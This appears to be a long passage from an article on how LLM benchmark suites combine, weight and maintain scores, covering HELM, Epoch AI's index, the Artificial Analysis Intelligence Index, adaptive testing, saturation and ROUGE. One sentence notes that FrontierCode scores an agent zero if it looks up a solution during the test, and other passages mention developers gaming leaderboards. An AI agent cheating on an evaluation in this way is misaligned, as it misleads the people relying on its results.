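B now leads, though neither A's nor B's scores have changed. The gap between two models' win rates depends on how many other models score between them. A's five-point lead on scenario 1 puts it only one place above B, because C and D both score lower than B. On scenario 3, B leads A by four points but ranks three places higher, because C and D score between them.

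A Bradley–Terry rating based on these wins would also put B first. When every pair of models is compared equally often, that method ranks them by total wins, and B has seven while A has six.

A stays ahead of B on mean score whichever other models are included, but the mean, unlike the win rate, depends on how widely each metric spreads the scores. Suppose the evaluator switches to a metric for scenario 3 that ranks the models in the same order but with wider gaps, so that A gets 60 and B gets 72. B's mean rises to 70.7, above A's, while all the win rates stay the same.

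In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) examined HELM's results for 37 models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model held the top two places, but their order depended on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse at everything, so the largest beats them on every scenario, while rivals beat them only on some. A developer could exploit this by entering many near-copies of its model, each with one extra mistake per scenario. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this deliberately, though the private testing on Chatbot Arena suggests that developers will use the advantages a leaderboard allows.

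Grouping the datasets differently can also change the ranking. A model that beats its rival on two datasets and loses on two others is tied with it, but if the evaluator merges the two wins into a single scenario, the model has one win and two losses. Missing results can also raise a model's rank. In another of the paper's examples, a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6 and ranks below a rival with 0.8 on all three datasets. If its third result is not reported, it averages 0.9 and ranks above the rival.

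To test how far HELM's ranking depended on its choice of scenarios, Perlitz and colleagues recalculated it 1,000 times, each time drawing 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, with repeats allowed. Pairs of models at the top swapped places in about 22% of cases, or 14% when each dataset counted as a separate scenario. They concluded that discussing HELM's top model was pointless.

That conclusion assumes that HELM's designers could just as well have chosen other scenarios, as Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the random draws must have left out summarization, and a supporter of HELM could fairly object that a suite without it would be a worse test of language models. But nobody thinks HELM's 16 datasets were the only reasonable selection, so a lead that disappears in a fifth of the draws is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

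### Benchmarks as elections

Mean win rate is a variant of the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked lower. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark ordinal if it combines the rankings from its tasks, as mean win rate does, and cardinal if it combines the numerical scores.

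The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every ordinal method has a flaw when there are at least three candidates. No method that turns any possible set of rankings into one overall ranking can meet all these conditions:

- If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Mean win rate breaks the second condition, as the example with C and D shows. A leaderboard that ranks models by a single benchmark meets the first two conditions and breaks the third. Adding a new model can't reverse the order of older ones on such a leaderboard, but only because it leaves out every other task. Cardinal methods fall outside the theorem because they use the scores themselves, but their rankings can change when the scale of the scores changes, as with the new metric for scenario 3.

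Zhang and Hardt then measured how sensitive existing benchmarks are to changes that shouldn't matter. The page for their software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), lists two examples: adding weak models and making harmless changes to the metric. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, they found that the more the rankings differed from task to task, the more sensitive the overall ranking was. They describe the rankings of existing benchmarks as highly unstable under such changes.

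Under mean win rate, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others, A and B, only if their order differs between scenarios. If A beats B on every scenario, A also beats every model that B beats, so no new model can put B ahead. But designers make a suite broad partly to find such differences. An evaluator can calculate win rates against a fixed panel of older models so that new entries don't change the existing order, although the choice of panel still affects it.

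Adding benchmarks can make a ranking more likely to hold up on new tasks but also more likely to change when competing models are added or scores are rescaled. Hardy and colleagues studied the first effect, finding that agent rankings became more reliable with tasks from more benchmarks, while Zhang and Hardt studied the second.

Even fairly similar tests can rank models differently. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, though all of them are multiple-choice exams.

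A developer who wants first place on an ordinal benchmark might cheat by training on some of its datasets. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that choosing which datasets to train on corresponds to shift bribery, a problem in voting theory in which a campaign pays voters to move its candidate up their rankings.

### How far the tests agree

The choice of method matters much less when the tests mostly agree, and several studies have found that they do. Many of these studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. If this sum, called the first component, accounts for nearly all the variation, one number can stand in for the whole set of scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares this with psychologists' idea of general intelligence, which describes how a person's abilities correlate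 rather than how many they have.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models that had not yet been trained for chat, using eight benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The next two, which emphasized mathematics and programming, brought the total to about 97%. The paper cites similar earlier results. Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance on the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE, and Burnell and colleagues found that three factors explained 82% of the variation in HELM's results.

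These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Ruan and colleagues used models of very different sizes, and the first component rose steadily with the amount of training computation. Such large differences in general ability raise the percentages, just as they raise HELM's correlations between accuracy and robustness.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. But Epoch AI also warns that release dates can raise these correlations, because some benchmarks have scores for models released as far apart as 2019 and 2025, and such models will rank the same way on almost any test.

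Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer and more varied tests. The first component of the data behind the ECI captured about half the variation, well below the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. The difference may be due partly to the greater variety of tests and partly to the many missing scores, which Epoch AI estimated from similar models.

A second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights on tests of agents that operate computers or do office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and of the hardest mathematics problems. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the highest values on it, while GPT-5 had one of the lowest. The pattern matched Anthropic's known focus on agents.

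The article offers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to a buyer with an unusual task. If one ability drives everything, the best model on the index will probably be good at that task too. If developers improve each ability separately, a high score is little evidence that a model can do work no developer has trained for. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation.

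Later studies confirm that a single scale generally fits well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fitted one ability score per model to 40 sets of test results and ratings, covering 733 model versions. The median correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.88, so the single score explained about 77% of the variation on a typical test. On the worst-fitting test it explained about half. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a separate collection of agent benchmarks, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's, so the broad order of models holds up even when the tests are different.

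Researchers disagree about how much structure remains. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the conflicting findings come partly from the choice of tests, since a factor can appear only if some test measures it. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides benchmark results into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Four of the ten runs settled on a somewhat different solution, so these axes are not completely stable.

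A small remainder can decide the order at the top, where the models are close together. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 points to 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points ahead on the company's own index. Two indices can disagree like this and still have a correlation of 0.9 or more across hundreds of models, because most pairs of models are so far apart that any reasonable index will order them correctly.

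### Order and distance

Studies that agree on the order of models may still disagree on how far apart they are. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to estimate model quality and calculated that the price of AI at constant quality was falling by 0.73 log points a year, which means prices roughly halved each year. When Zhu left out the benchmarks flagged for possible contamination, the ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure. Anyone who uses an index to measure progress or value for money therefore needs stronger evidence than a stable ranking.

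Sources also disagree about whether equal distances on such an index mean equal differences in ability. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise in the ECI from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. An Elo rating at least indicates the chance of beating a rival, but that doesn't measure the amount of ability either. The objection seems right, since a different curve in Epoch AI's formula could fit the same scores and yield different distances.

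Small technical decisions can also matter. Epoch AI's statistical method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. A model's ECI can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models, so item response theory doesn't fully remove the dependence on other models that affects win rates. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the ECI is harder to interpret than METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. However, the ECI can combine many more benchmarks.

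### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. It is a weighted index in which each of the four categories of test counts for a quarter:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1,812 |
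| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Operates business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research at the command line | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
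| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts and admits ignorance | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Six models came first on at least one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 12 points behind the leader overall.

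The nine tests don't share a unit. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase with an Elo rating from paired comparisons, while an answer on GDP.pdf counts only if it meets every criterion in a rubric. The Elo rating must be converted before it can be averaged with percentages, and the conversion affects how much a lead on that test adds to the average.

The choice of questions can widen the gap between models' scores. CritPt has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models also solved the 30 easier problems, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of six points instead of 11. Leaving out the easier problems helps to separate the best models, but it also gives physics more influence on the index than its 10% weight suggests.

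The order at the top also depends on the weights. Opus 5.5 was four points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and four points behind it on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the first test to the second would cut Opus's overall lead by 0.8 points, nearly all of it. Few people could say with confidence that coding deserves 15% of the weight and that command-line scientific work doesn't deserve 25%.

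Replacing the tests can have a bigger effect than changing the weights. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine tests in the index at the start of September, and none of them was in version 5 in the same form. GPT-6 Astra had 61 points on the old tests, five fewer than Fable 5.1. On the new ones it had 57 but ranked above Fable 5.1. Its score fell because the tests changed, not because the model became worse, so its September and October scores can't be compared. The lead of the best model over the best open-weight one likewise grew from three points to 12 when version 5 replaced version 4.3. Some changes were meant to prevent gaming, which is a risk for any well-known index. In September, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private tests, and private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index.

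By 17 November the order at the top had changed again, this time because of new models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The agreement between the two indexes makes it more likely that Fable 5.2 is the strongest model across a wide range of tasks, although both rely on similar kinds of test.

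The agreement doesn't extend to every composite. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, and criticize suites that choose fields by share of economic output. Their choice is more useful to someone tracking the leading models than to an employer in an industry they leave out, such as government or real estate.

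A gap of 20 points or more on the Intelligence Index is good evidence that one model will do better than another on most text-based work in English, because the tests tend to rank models that far apart in the same order, but a gap of one or two points is not good evidence of this. Even a clear overall gain may not improve performance on a particular job. GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point rise came with no improvement on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, so a software company would have had little reason to switch for that rise alone.

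The index's headline figures come from models at their highest effort settings. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 instead of 58, at about a tenth of the cost per task. GPT-6.1 Sol came within three points of Opus 5.5's best score at $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus. Someone with thousands of routine tasks might reasonably choose the third-place model.

A buyer can't tell from any of these aggregates whether the top model is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

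## What a broad suite costs and how it ages

For HELM's first release in 2022, Liang and colleagues carried out 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The 30 models processed about 12.2 billion tokens, or roughly 400 million each. Access to commercial models cost $38,001. Running the open models took about 19,500 hours of GPU time, equivalent to more than two years on a single chip.

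The work multiplied because most prompts included five solved examples, each test ran three times with different examples, and the robustness and fairness scores required altered copies of the questions. These totals leave out the researchers' time.

### What HELM Lite gave up

The same group released HELM Lite in December 2023. Liang, Mai and colleagues described the original suite, which they now called HELM Classic, as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". They explained each cut:

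| What HELM Lite dropped | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two of the three runs of each test | To save work, in the hope that overall results would stay stable |
| Altered copies for robustness and fairness | These scores closely followed accuracy |
| Calibration | Many newer services don't disclose probabilities |
| Predicting the text of long documents | Same reason, and long texts are awkward to split and score |
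| Searching for relevant passages | Very expensive |

Calibration would have been dropped even with a larger budget, but the other cuts were made mostly to save money. Dropping the repeated runs was reasonable for most models because their scores had usually changed little between runs, though GPT-3's had varied widely on one test. A reader who sees only one run can't tell whether a low score comes from an unlucky choice of examples.

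The savings allowed HELM Lite to add medicine, law and translation, but it sampled these fields thinly. It used at most 1,000 questions per scenario and only five of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, its law benchmark. It kept the fairly broad coverage and common test conditions of holistic evaluation, but stopped measuring most qualities other than accuracy.

### HELM Capabilities and its relatives

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM (2025) introduced HELM Capabilities, which tested 22 models on five scenarios:

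- MMLU-Pro, for general knowledge
- GPQA, for scientific reasoning
- IFEval, for following precise instructions
- WildBench, for responding to real users' requests
- Omni-MATH, for olympiad-level mathematics

None of HELM Lite's ten scenarios remained, although MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The designers picked one test per capability, considering whether the best models had saturated it and how recent, clear, widely used and reproducible it was. They kept HELM's practice of running every model themselves and publishing all the prompts and answers. They replaced the mean win rate with a mean score, because win rates depend on which models are included.

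Developers and leaderboards often publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 72B scored 55.3% in HELM Capabilities, 51.4% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 71.6% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, while its developer, Alibaba, reported 58.1%. An evaluator who saved money by copying scores from different sources instead of running every model again could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

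The newer scenarios also added grading expenses. On WildBench and Omni-MATH, three language models graded every answer, so each tested model's roughly 2,000 answers required about 6,000 gradings. The designers also had to fix faults in the grading, which someone has to find by reading the outputs. Omni-MATH's official instructions led judges to misread long, wrong answers, and GPQA's official software missed correct answers when a model put the letter in bold.

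HELM's software also became the basis for more specialized suites. Stanford CRFM lists MedHELM for medical tasks, VHELM for models that interpret images and HEIM for models that create them, along with suites for audio, tables and business uses. Other leaderboards cover individual languages, including Thai and Arabic.

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards will get no new evaluations, but they and the code will stay online, and volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time. The policy gives no reason for the decision, though it cites a "lack of bandwidth" to explain why the maintainers can no longer support research collaborations.

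A suite can deteriorate even if nobody changes it. The policy warns that HELM's tests may stop working when outside companies change their services or withdraw models. This will happen to the toxicity metric when Perspective API closes. Old errors can also come to light. Two days after maintenance mode began, and nearly six months after the leaderboard's launch, a correction to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reported that a bug had left out the passages that some questions were about. Fixing it changed some scores slightly.

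### Spending questions where they matter

Evaluators have a growing incentive to ask fewer questions, because long agent tasks cost far more than multiple-choice questions. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, then the most expensive model available, cost $1.78 per task on its Intelligence Index. On the harder tests the company introduced in October, Claude Opus 5.5 cost more than five times as much.

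Perlitz and colleagues, who showed how easily HELM's top places could change, also proposed a more efficient way to produce its ranking. Their method, Flash-HELM, first gives every model a few questions per scenario to find its approximate rank. It then gives more questions only to the models near the top, since readers care most about their order. This often cut computation by a factor of 100 or more with little loss of reliability.

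Testing 40 models on 1,000 questions each takes 40,000 answers. If an evaluator drops 30 models after 20 questions and seven more after 200, and tests only the last three on all 1,000, the total is 5,000. But the evaluator may drop a good model that did badly on its first 20 questions by chance.

Adaptive testing saves questions in another way, by choosing them to suit each model. HELM's version uses the Rasch model, one of the simplest forms of item response theory. It gives each language model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and calculates the chance of a right answer from the difference:

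P(right answer) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

Epoch AI's formula for its capabilities index is similar but adds a slope for each benchmark. In the Rasch model, every question has the same slope, so questions differ only in difficulty. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the answer provides *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the model's ability:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information |
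|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.105 |

A question that the model has an even chance of answering correctly gives about as much information about its ability as 14 questions it will almost certainly get right. The software therefore picks a question near the model's estimated ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. But someone must first estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of many earlier models, so the method can't shorten a new benchmark until enough models have taken it.

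Stanford CRFM fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models' answers to more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets on five HELM leaderboards, then used it to predict whether held-out answers were right. The predictions had an AUC of 0.83, which means the Rasch model would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help choose which questions to ask, but not to replace asking them.

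The announcement demonstrates adaptive testing on only one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one dataset, CivilComments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive testing estimated the model's ability much more accurately than random selection did. The announcement also reports that Rasch abilities correlated at 0.99 with average scores on CivilComments and ranked the models identically. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when every model answers the same questions, the Rasch ability depends only on the number of right answers.

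### Are the clever methods necessary?

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, argue that researchers have overcomplicated this problem. An evaluator has to choose a small set of questions and then predict the full score from the answers. Statisticians have long had tools for both steps. Feature selection chooses the most useful inputs, and multiple regression predicts a number from several inputs.

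For the first step, Bowyer and colleagues use a method that selects questions whose results are closely related to the overall score but not to each other. If the same earlier models got two questions right, asking both adds little. A question that all the earlier models got right doesn't help distinguish strong models from weak ones. For the second step, they use a regression that can account for pairs of questions, since getting two particular questions right may reveal more about a model than the two results considered separately.

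One test of the approach used HELM Lite results from about 80 models. With 30 earlier models to learn from and only 5% of the questions, it predicted scores and rankings better than existing methods, including one based on item response theory. Adding the new regression to those methods also improved them. With very few earlier models, however, the new approach did worse.

These results make it hard to justify a complicated statistical model for predicting the score on a fixed benchmark. They are weaker evidence against HELM's adaptive testing, because the methods that Bowyer and colleagues compare give every model the same short test, while adaptive testing chooses new questions for a model based on its earlier answers. Their result doesn't show whether a fixed short test or an adaptive one works better for a single new model.

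### Ranks are cheaper than profiles

A short test can give a fairly good overall ranking and still be a poor guide to what each model does well or badly. Chance errors on different scenarios partly cancel in an average, but they remain in the separate scores. For a model that gets about half the questions right on each of 16 scenarios, the usual 95% margins of error are roughly:

| Questions per scenario | Margin for one scenario | Margin for the average of all 16 |
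|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±0.8 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±2.5 points |
| 20 | ±22 points | ±5.5 points |

With 20 questions per scenario, an evaluator can still separate a strong model from a weak one overall. But a hospital that needs only the medical score would learn very little from it, because it could be wrong by 22 points. Results for smaller groups of questions are even less certain. HELM's finding that typing errors hurt OPT's performance far more on comments mentioning Black people came from one such group.

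Regression can reduce these errors by using the pattern of earlier models' results, but it assumes that a new model has similar strengths and weaknesses. It will be least reliable for a model that breaks the pattern, which is the kind of model a profile should reveal. Questions that every earlier model answered correctly don't help to rank models, but leaving them out has a similar drawback, because a new model that fails them may have a serious fault.

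Stanford CRFM's HELM Long Context leaderboard tests how models handle very long documents. It used only 100 questions for each of its five tasks, but each question could come with up to 128,000 words of text. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with that of HELM Capabilities, so someone who wanted only a ranking could have skipped the new tests. But the individual scores showed a weakness that a buyer at the time could not have learned about from the ranks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, first on both leaderboards, got 97% of the multiple-choice questions about novels right but scored only 21% when it had to find and repeat one of several similar passages from a long conversation. None of the models compared, all now old, scored above 26% on that second task.

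### How long a test lasts

Most methods for shortening tests depend on results from earlier models, but by the time those results exist, the test may be too easy for the best models. Stanford HAI reports that some evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

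The history of Artificial Analysis' index shows the pace. VentureBeat described the overhaul of January 2026, which removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and AIME 2025 (an American mathematics competition), as a response to tests becoming obsolete almost as fast as models improve. Several of the tests that have come and gone since August 2025 lasted less than a year, according to the version history that Artificial Analysis publishes:

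| Test | Joined the index | Left the index | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 | Removed |
| IFBench (following instructions) | August 2025 | June 2026 | Removed as saturated |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | September 2025 | June 2026 | Replaced by Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | September 2025 | June 2026 | Replaced by τ³-Banking |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | January 2026 | October 2026 | Removed |
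| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | Replaced by Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | June 2026 | September 2026 | Replaced by AutomationBench-AA |

Artificial Analysis said it dropped IFBench and later GPQA Diamond from its index because of saturation, but it also made changes because it wanted more realistic work and tests that are harder to game. It held back some updates during 2026 to keep the index stable while developers released major models, then made an interim change in September because the models were improving so fast.

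LLM judges also need replacing. When Google withdrew the version of Gemini that graded AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis had to switch models, and it changed the grader again in August 2026. A new judge may be stricter or more lenient, so scores may not be comparable even when the questions stay the same. An evaluator who wants to keep a test constant for years needs a grader that will remain available, such as an open-weight model or a program that checks answers by fixed rules.

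### Measuring a benchmark's health

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, tried to measure which tests are still useful. They collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. From 416 candidate benchmarks they kept 158, leaving out any with results from fewer than three models. Each benchmark gets three scores between 0 and 1:

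- **Discrimination** combines the share of model pairs whose scores clearly differ with the gap between high and low scores, ignoring the top and bottom tenth.
- **Anti-saturation** is mainly the room left for improvement. A fifth of it comes from a projection of the average score 30 days ahead.
- **Impact** is higher when more models, especially capable ones, report results on the benchmark.

A statistical procedure sets the weights, which turn out to be nearly equal:

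Health = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact

To avoid circular reasoning, Zhu and colleagues judge how capable a model is from its results on all the other benchmarks. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | Rank | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ZeroBench | 7 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
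| AIME 2025 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| HumanEval | 113 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K | 140 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

GSM8K and HumanEval, both part of HELM in 2022, rank low, as expected. AIME 2025's rank of 16th out of 158 is harder to defend, because models had little room left to improve on it and Artificial Analysis had already dropped it. It ranked that high largely because developers reported scores for 61 models. If the health score left out impact and scaled up the other weights to match, AIME 2025 would score 0.39, compared with 0.70 for ZeroBench, a much harder test of visual reasoning. Wide use makes it easier to compare many models, but developers choose which results to report, and a test can be widely reported even when it is too easy to be much use.

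Some scores also rest on very few results. Only four models reported HumanEval results, and all six pairs of them differed clearly, so HumanEval got a perfect mark for that part of discrimination. With so few models, that mark is weak evidence of how well the benchmark would separate a larger group.

The ratings can age quickly. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first on data up to April 2026, but in October Artificial Analysis replaced it in its index with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions. The original test's creators had chosen questions partly by how certain models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered them. This may have put those models at a disadvantage, which the health score doesn't measure, so Artificial Analysis advises against comparing them directly with other models on this test.

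The index can't separate saturation from contamination either. A benchmark loses anti-saturation points when scores rise, whether models have mastered the subject or the questions have leaked into training data. A buyer needs to know which happened, because only mastery will carry over to new questions.

### Keeping questions secret

Evaluators can try to disguise material that models may already have seen. The HELM Long Context tests based on novels use new names for the main characters, so Mrs Ramsay in Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* becomes Mrs Bronwyn. This stops a model from finding an answer by name alone, but one that knows the book well could still recognize it from the rest of the text.

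Keeping the questions private gives stronger protection. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed 600 questions it had published with the first version, along with questions that had become too easy. Tests of agents need a further safeguard, since an agent may be able to look up a solution during the test. FrontierCode gives an attempt a score of zero if a scan of the agent's actions shows that it looked up a solution.

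Keeping a test private makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, so users have to rely on the owner to find them. HELM made outside checking easier by publishing its prompts and answers. AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis' own test of reasoning over long documents, had 100 public questions, and the company later corrected the answer keys for 16 of them. A flawless model could have lost up to 16 points on the original version.

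## Long-form writing

Most scores in broad suites come from short answers. Long-form generation means writing several paragraphs or more with no single right answer, such as a research report, a story or a book summary. It is a different task from handling long input, since a model can read a whole novel and answer a question about it with one letter, or write a long story from a one-line prompt. HELM Long Context gives models very long documents, but only one of its five tests requires a long response.

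### Why long answers are hard to score

Ten experts who write a report on the same question will produce ten different reports, and several may be equally good. Comparing a new report with any one of them is therefore a poor test of the new report's quality.

Errors in a long text are scattered among many correct claims. A 3,000-word report might make 100 factual claims, three of them wrong, and a grader has to find those three and decide how much they matter. Other faults only become clear across longer stretches of text. A later chapter may contradict an earlier one, or a report may cover its topic at length without answering the question.

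Human readers can catch such faults, but they are slow and expensive. HELM's disinformation tests had no established automatic metric, so Liang and colleagues paid crowdworkers $5.50 per task and had three of them rate each text. To save time and money, the researchers used human ratings for only six of their 30 models, even though the texts were short headlines and social media posts.

Grading longer texts strains a budget much more. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected 640 research reports averaging about 10,000 tokens and paid experts about $2,260 to grade them, or $3.50 per report. In English, a report of that length has roughly 7,500 words and takes half an hour to read. Even if only one expert read each report, the pay comes to about $7 an hour. Some of the grades used as the standard for judging automatic graders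 may therefore reflect quick reading.

### Counting shared words

For two decades, the usual way to avoid paying readers was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for scoring summaries. HELM's metric for summaries, ROUGE-2, counts shared word pairs. Its most common form is:

ROUGE-2 = 2 × shared pairs/(pairs in the summary + pairs in the reference)

ROUGE-L replaces pairs with the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

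ROUGE-L = 2 × length of that series/(words in the summary + words in the reference)

Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference summary is "On Monday the council voted to close the old bridge", which has ten words and nine pairs:

| Summary | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday the council voted not to close the old bridge | 8 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Councillors decided on Monday that the ageing bridge will shut | 1 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

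The summary that reverses the council's decision gets a nearly perfect ROUGE-L score, while the accurate paraphrase scores less than half as much. ROUGE-L penalizes the added "not" no more than any other extra word.

ROUGE might still be useful for comparing models, because researchers average it over hundreds of summaries. If summaries from worse models shared fewer words with the references, the average would rank the models correctly even if some individual scores were misleading.

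### HELM's news summaries

The longest texts that models wrote in HELM's core scenarios were news summaries of about one to three sentences. The main evidence of their quality was their average ROUGE-2 score, since HELM reported no calibration, robustness or fairness scores for these summaries. On XSUM, a set of BBC articles, TNLG v2 led with 17.9 points out of 100, OPT (175B) came second with 15.6, and no other model scored above 14.

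Liang and colleagues concluded that automatic scores largely failed to distinguish better summaries from worse ones. The first version of their paper included human ratings of 13 sets of summaries and described ROUGE-2 as "anti-correlated" with those ratings. A later version omitted the ratings.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, give a fuller account of this human evaluation. They tested ten language models and two older systems trained specifically to summarize, using 100 articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Three crowdworkers rated each summary. They marked whether it was faithful to the article, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for XSUM:

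| Source of the summaries | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, no examples in the prompt | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| text-davinci-002, five examples | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| OPT (175B), five examples | 0.67 | 4.80 | 4.01 |
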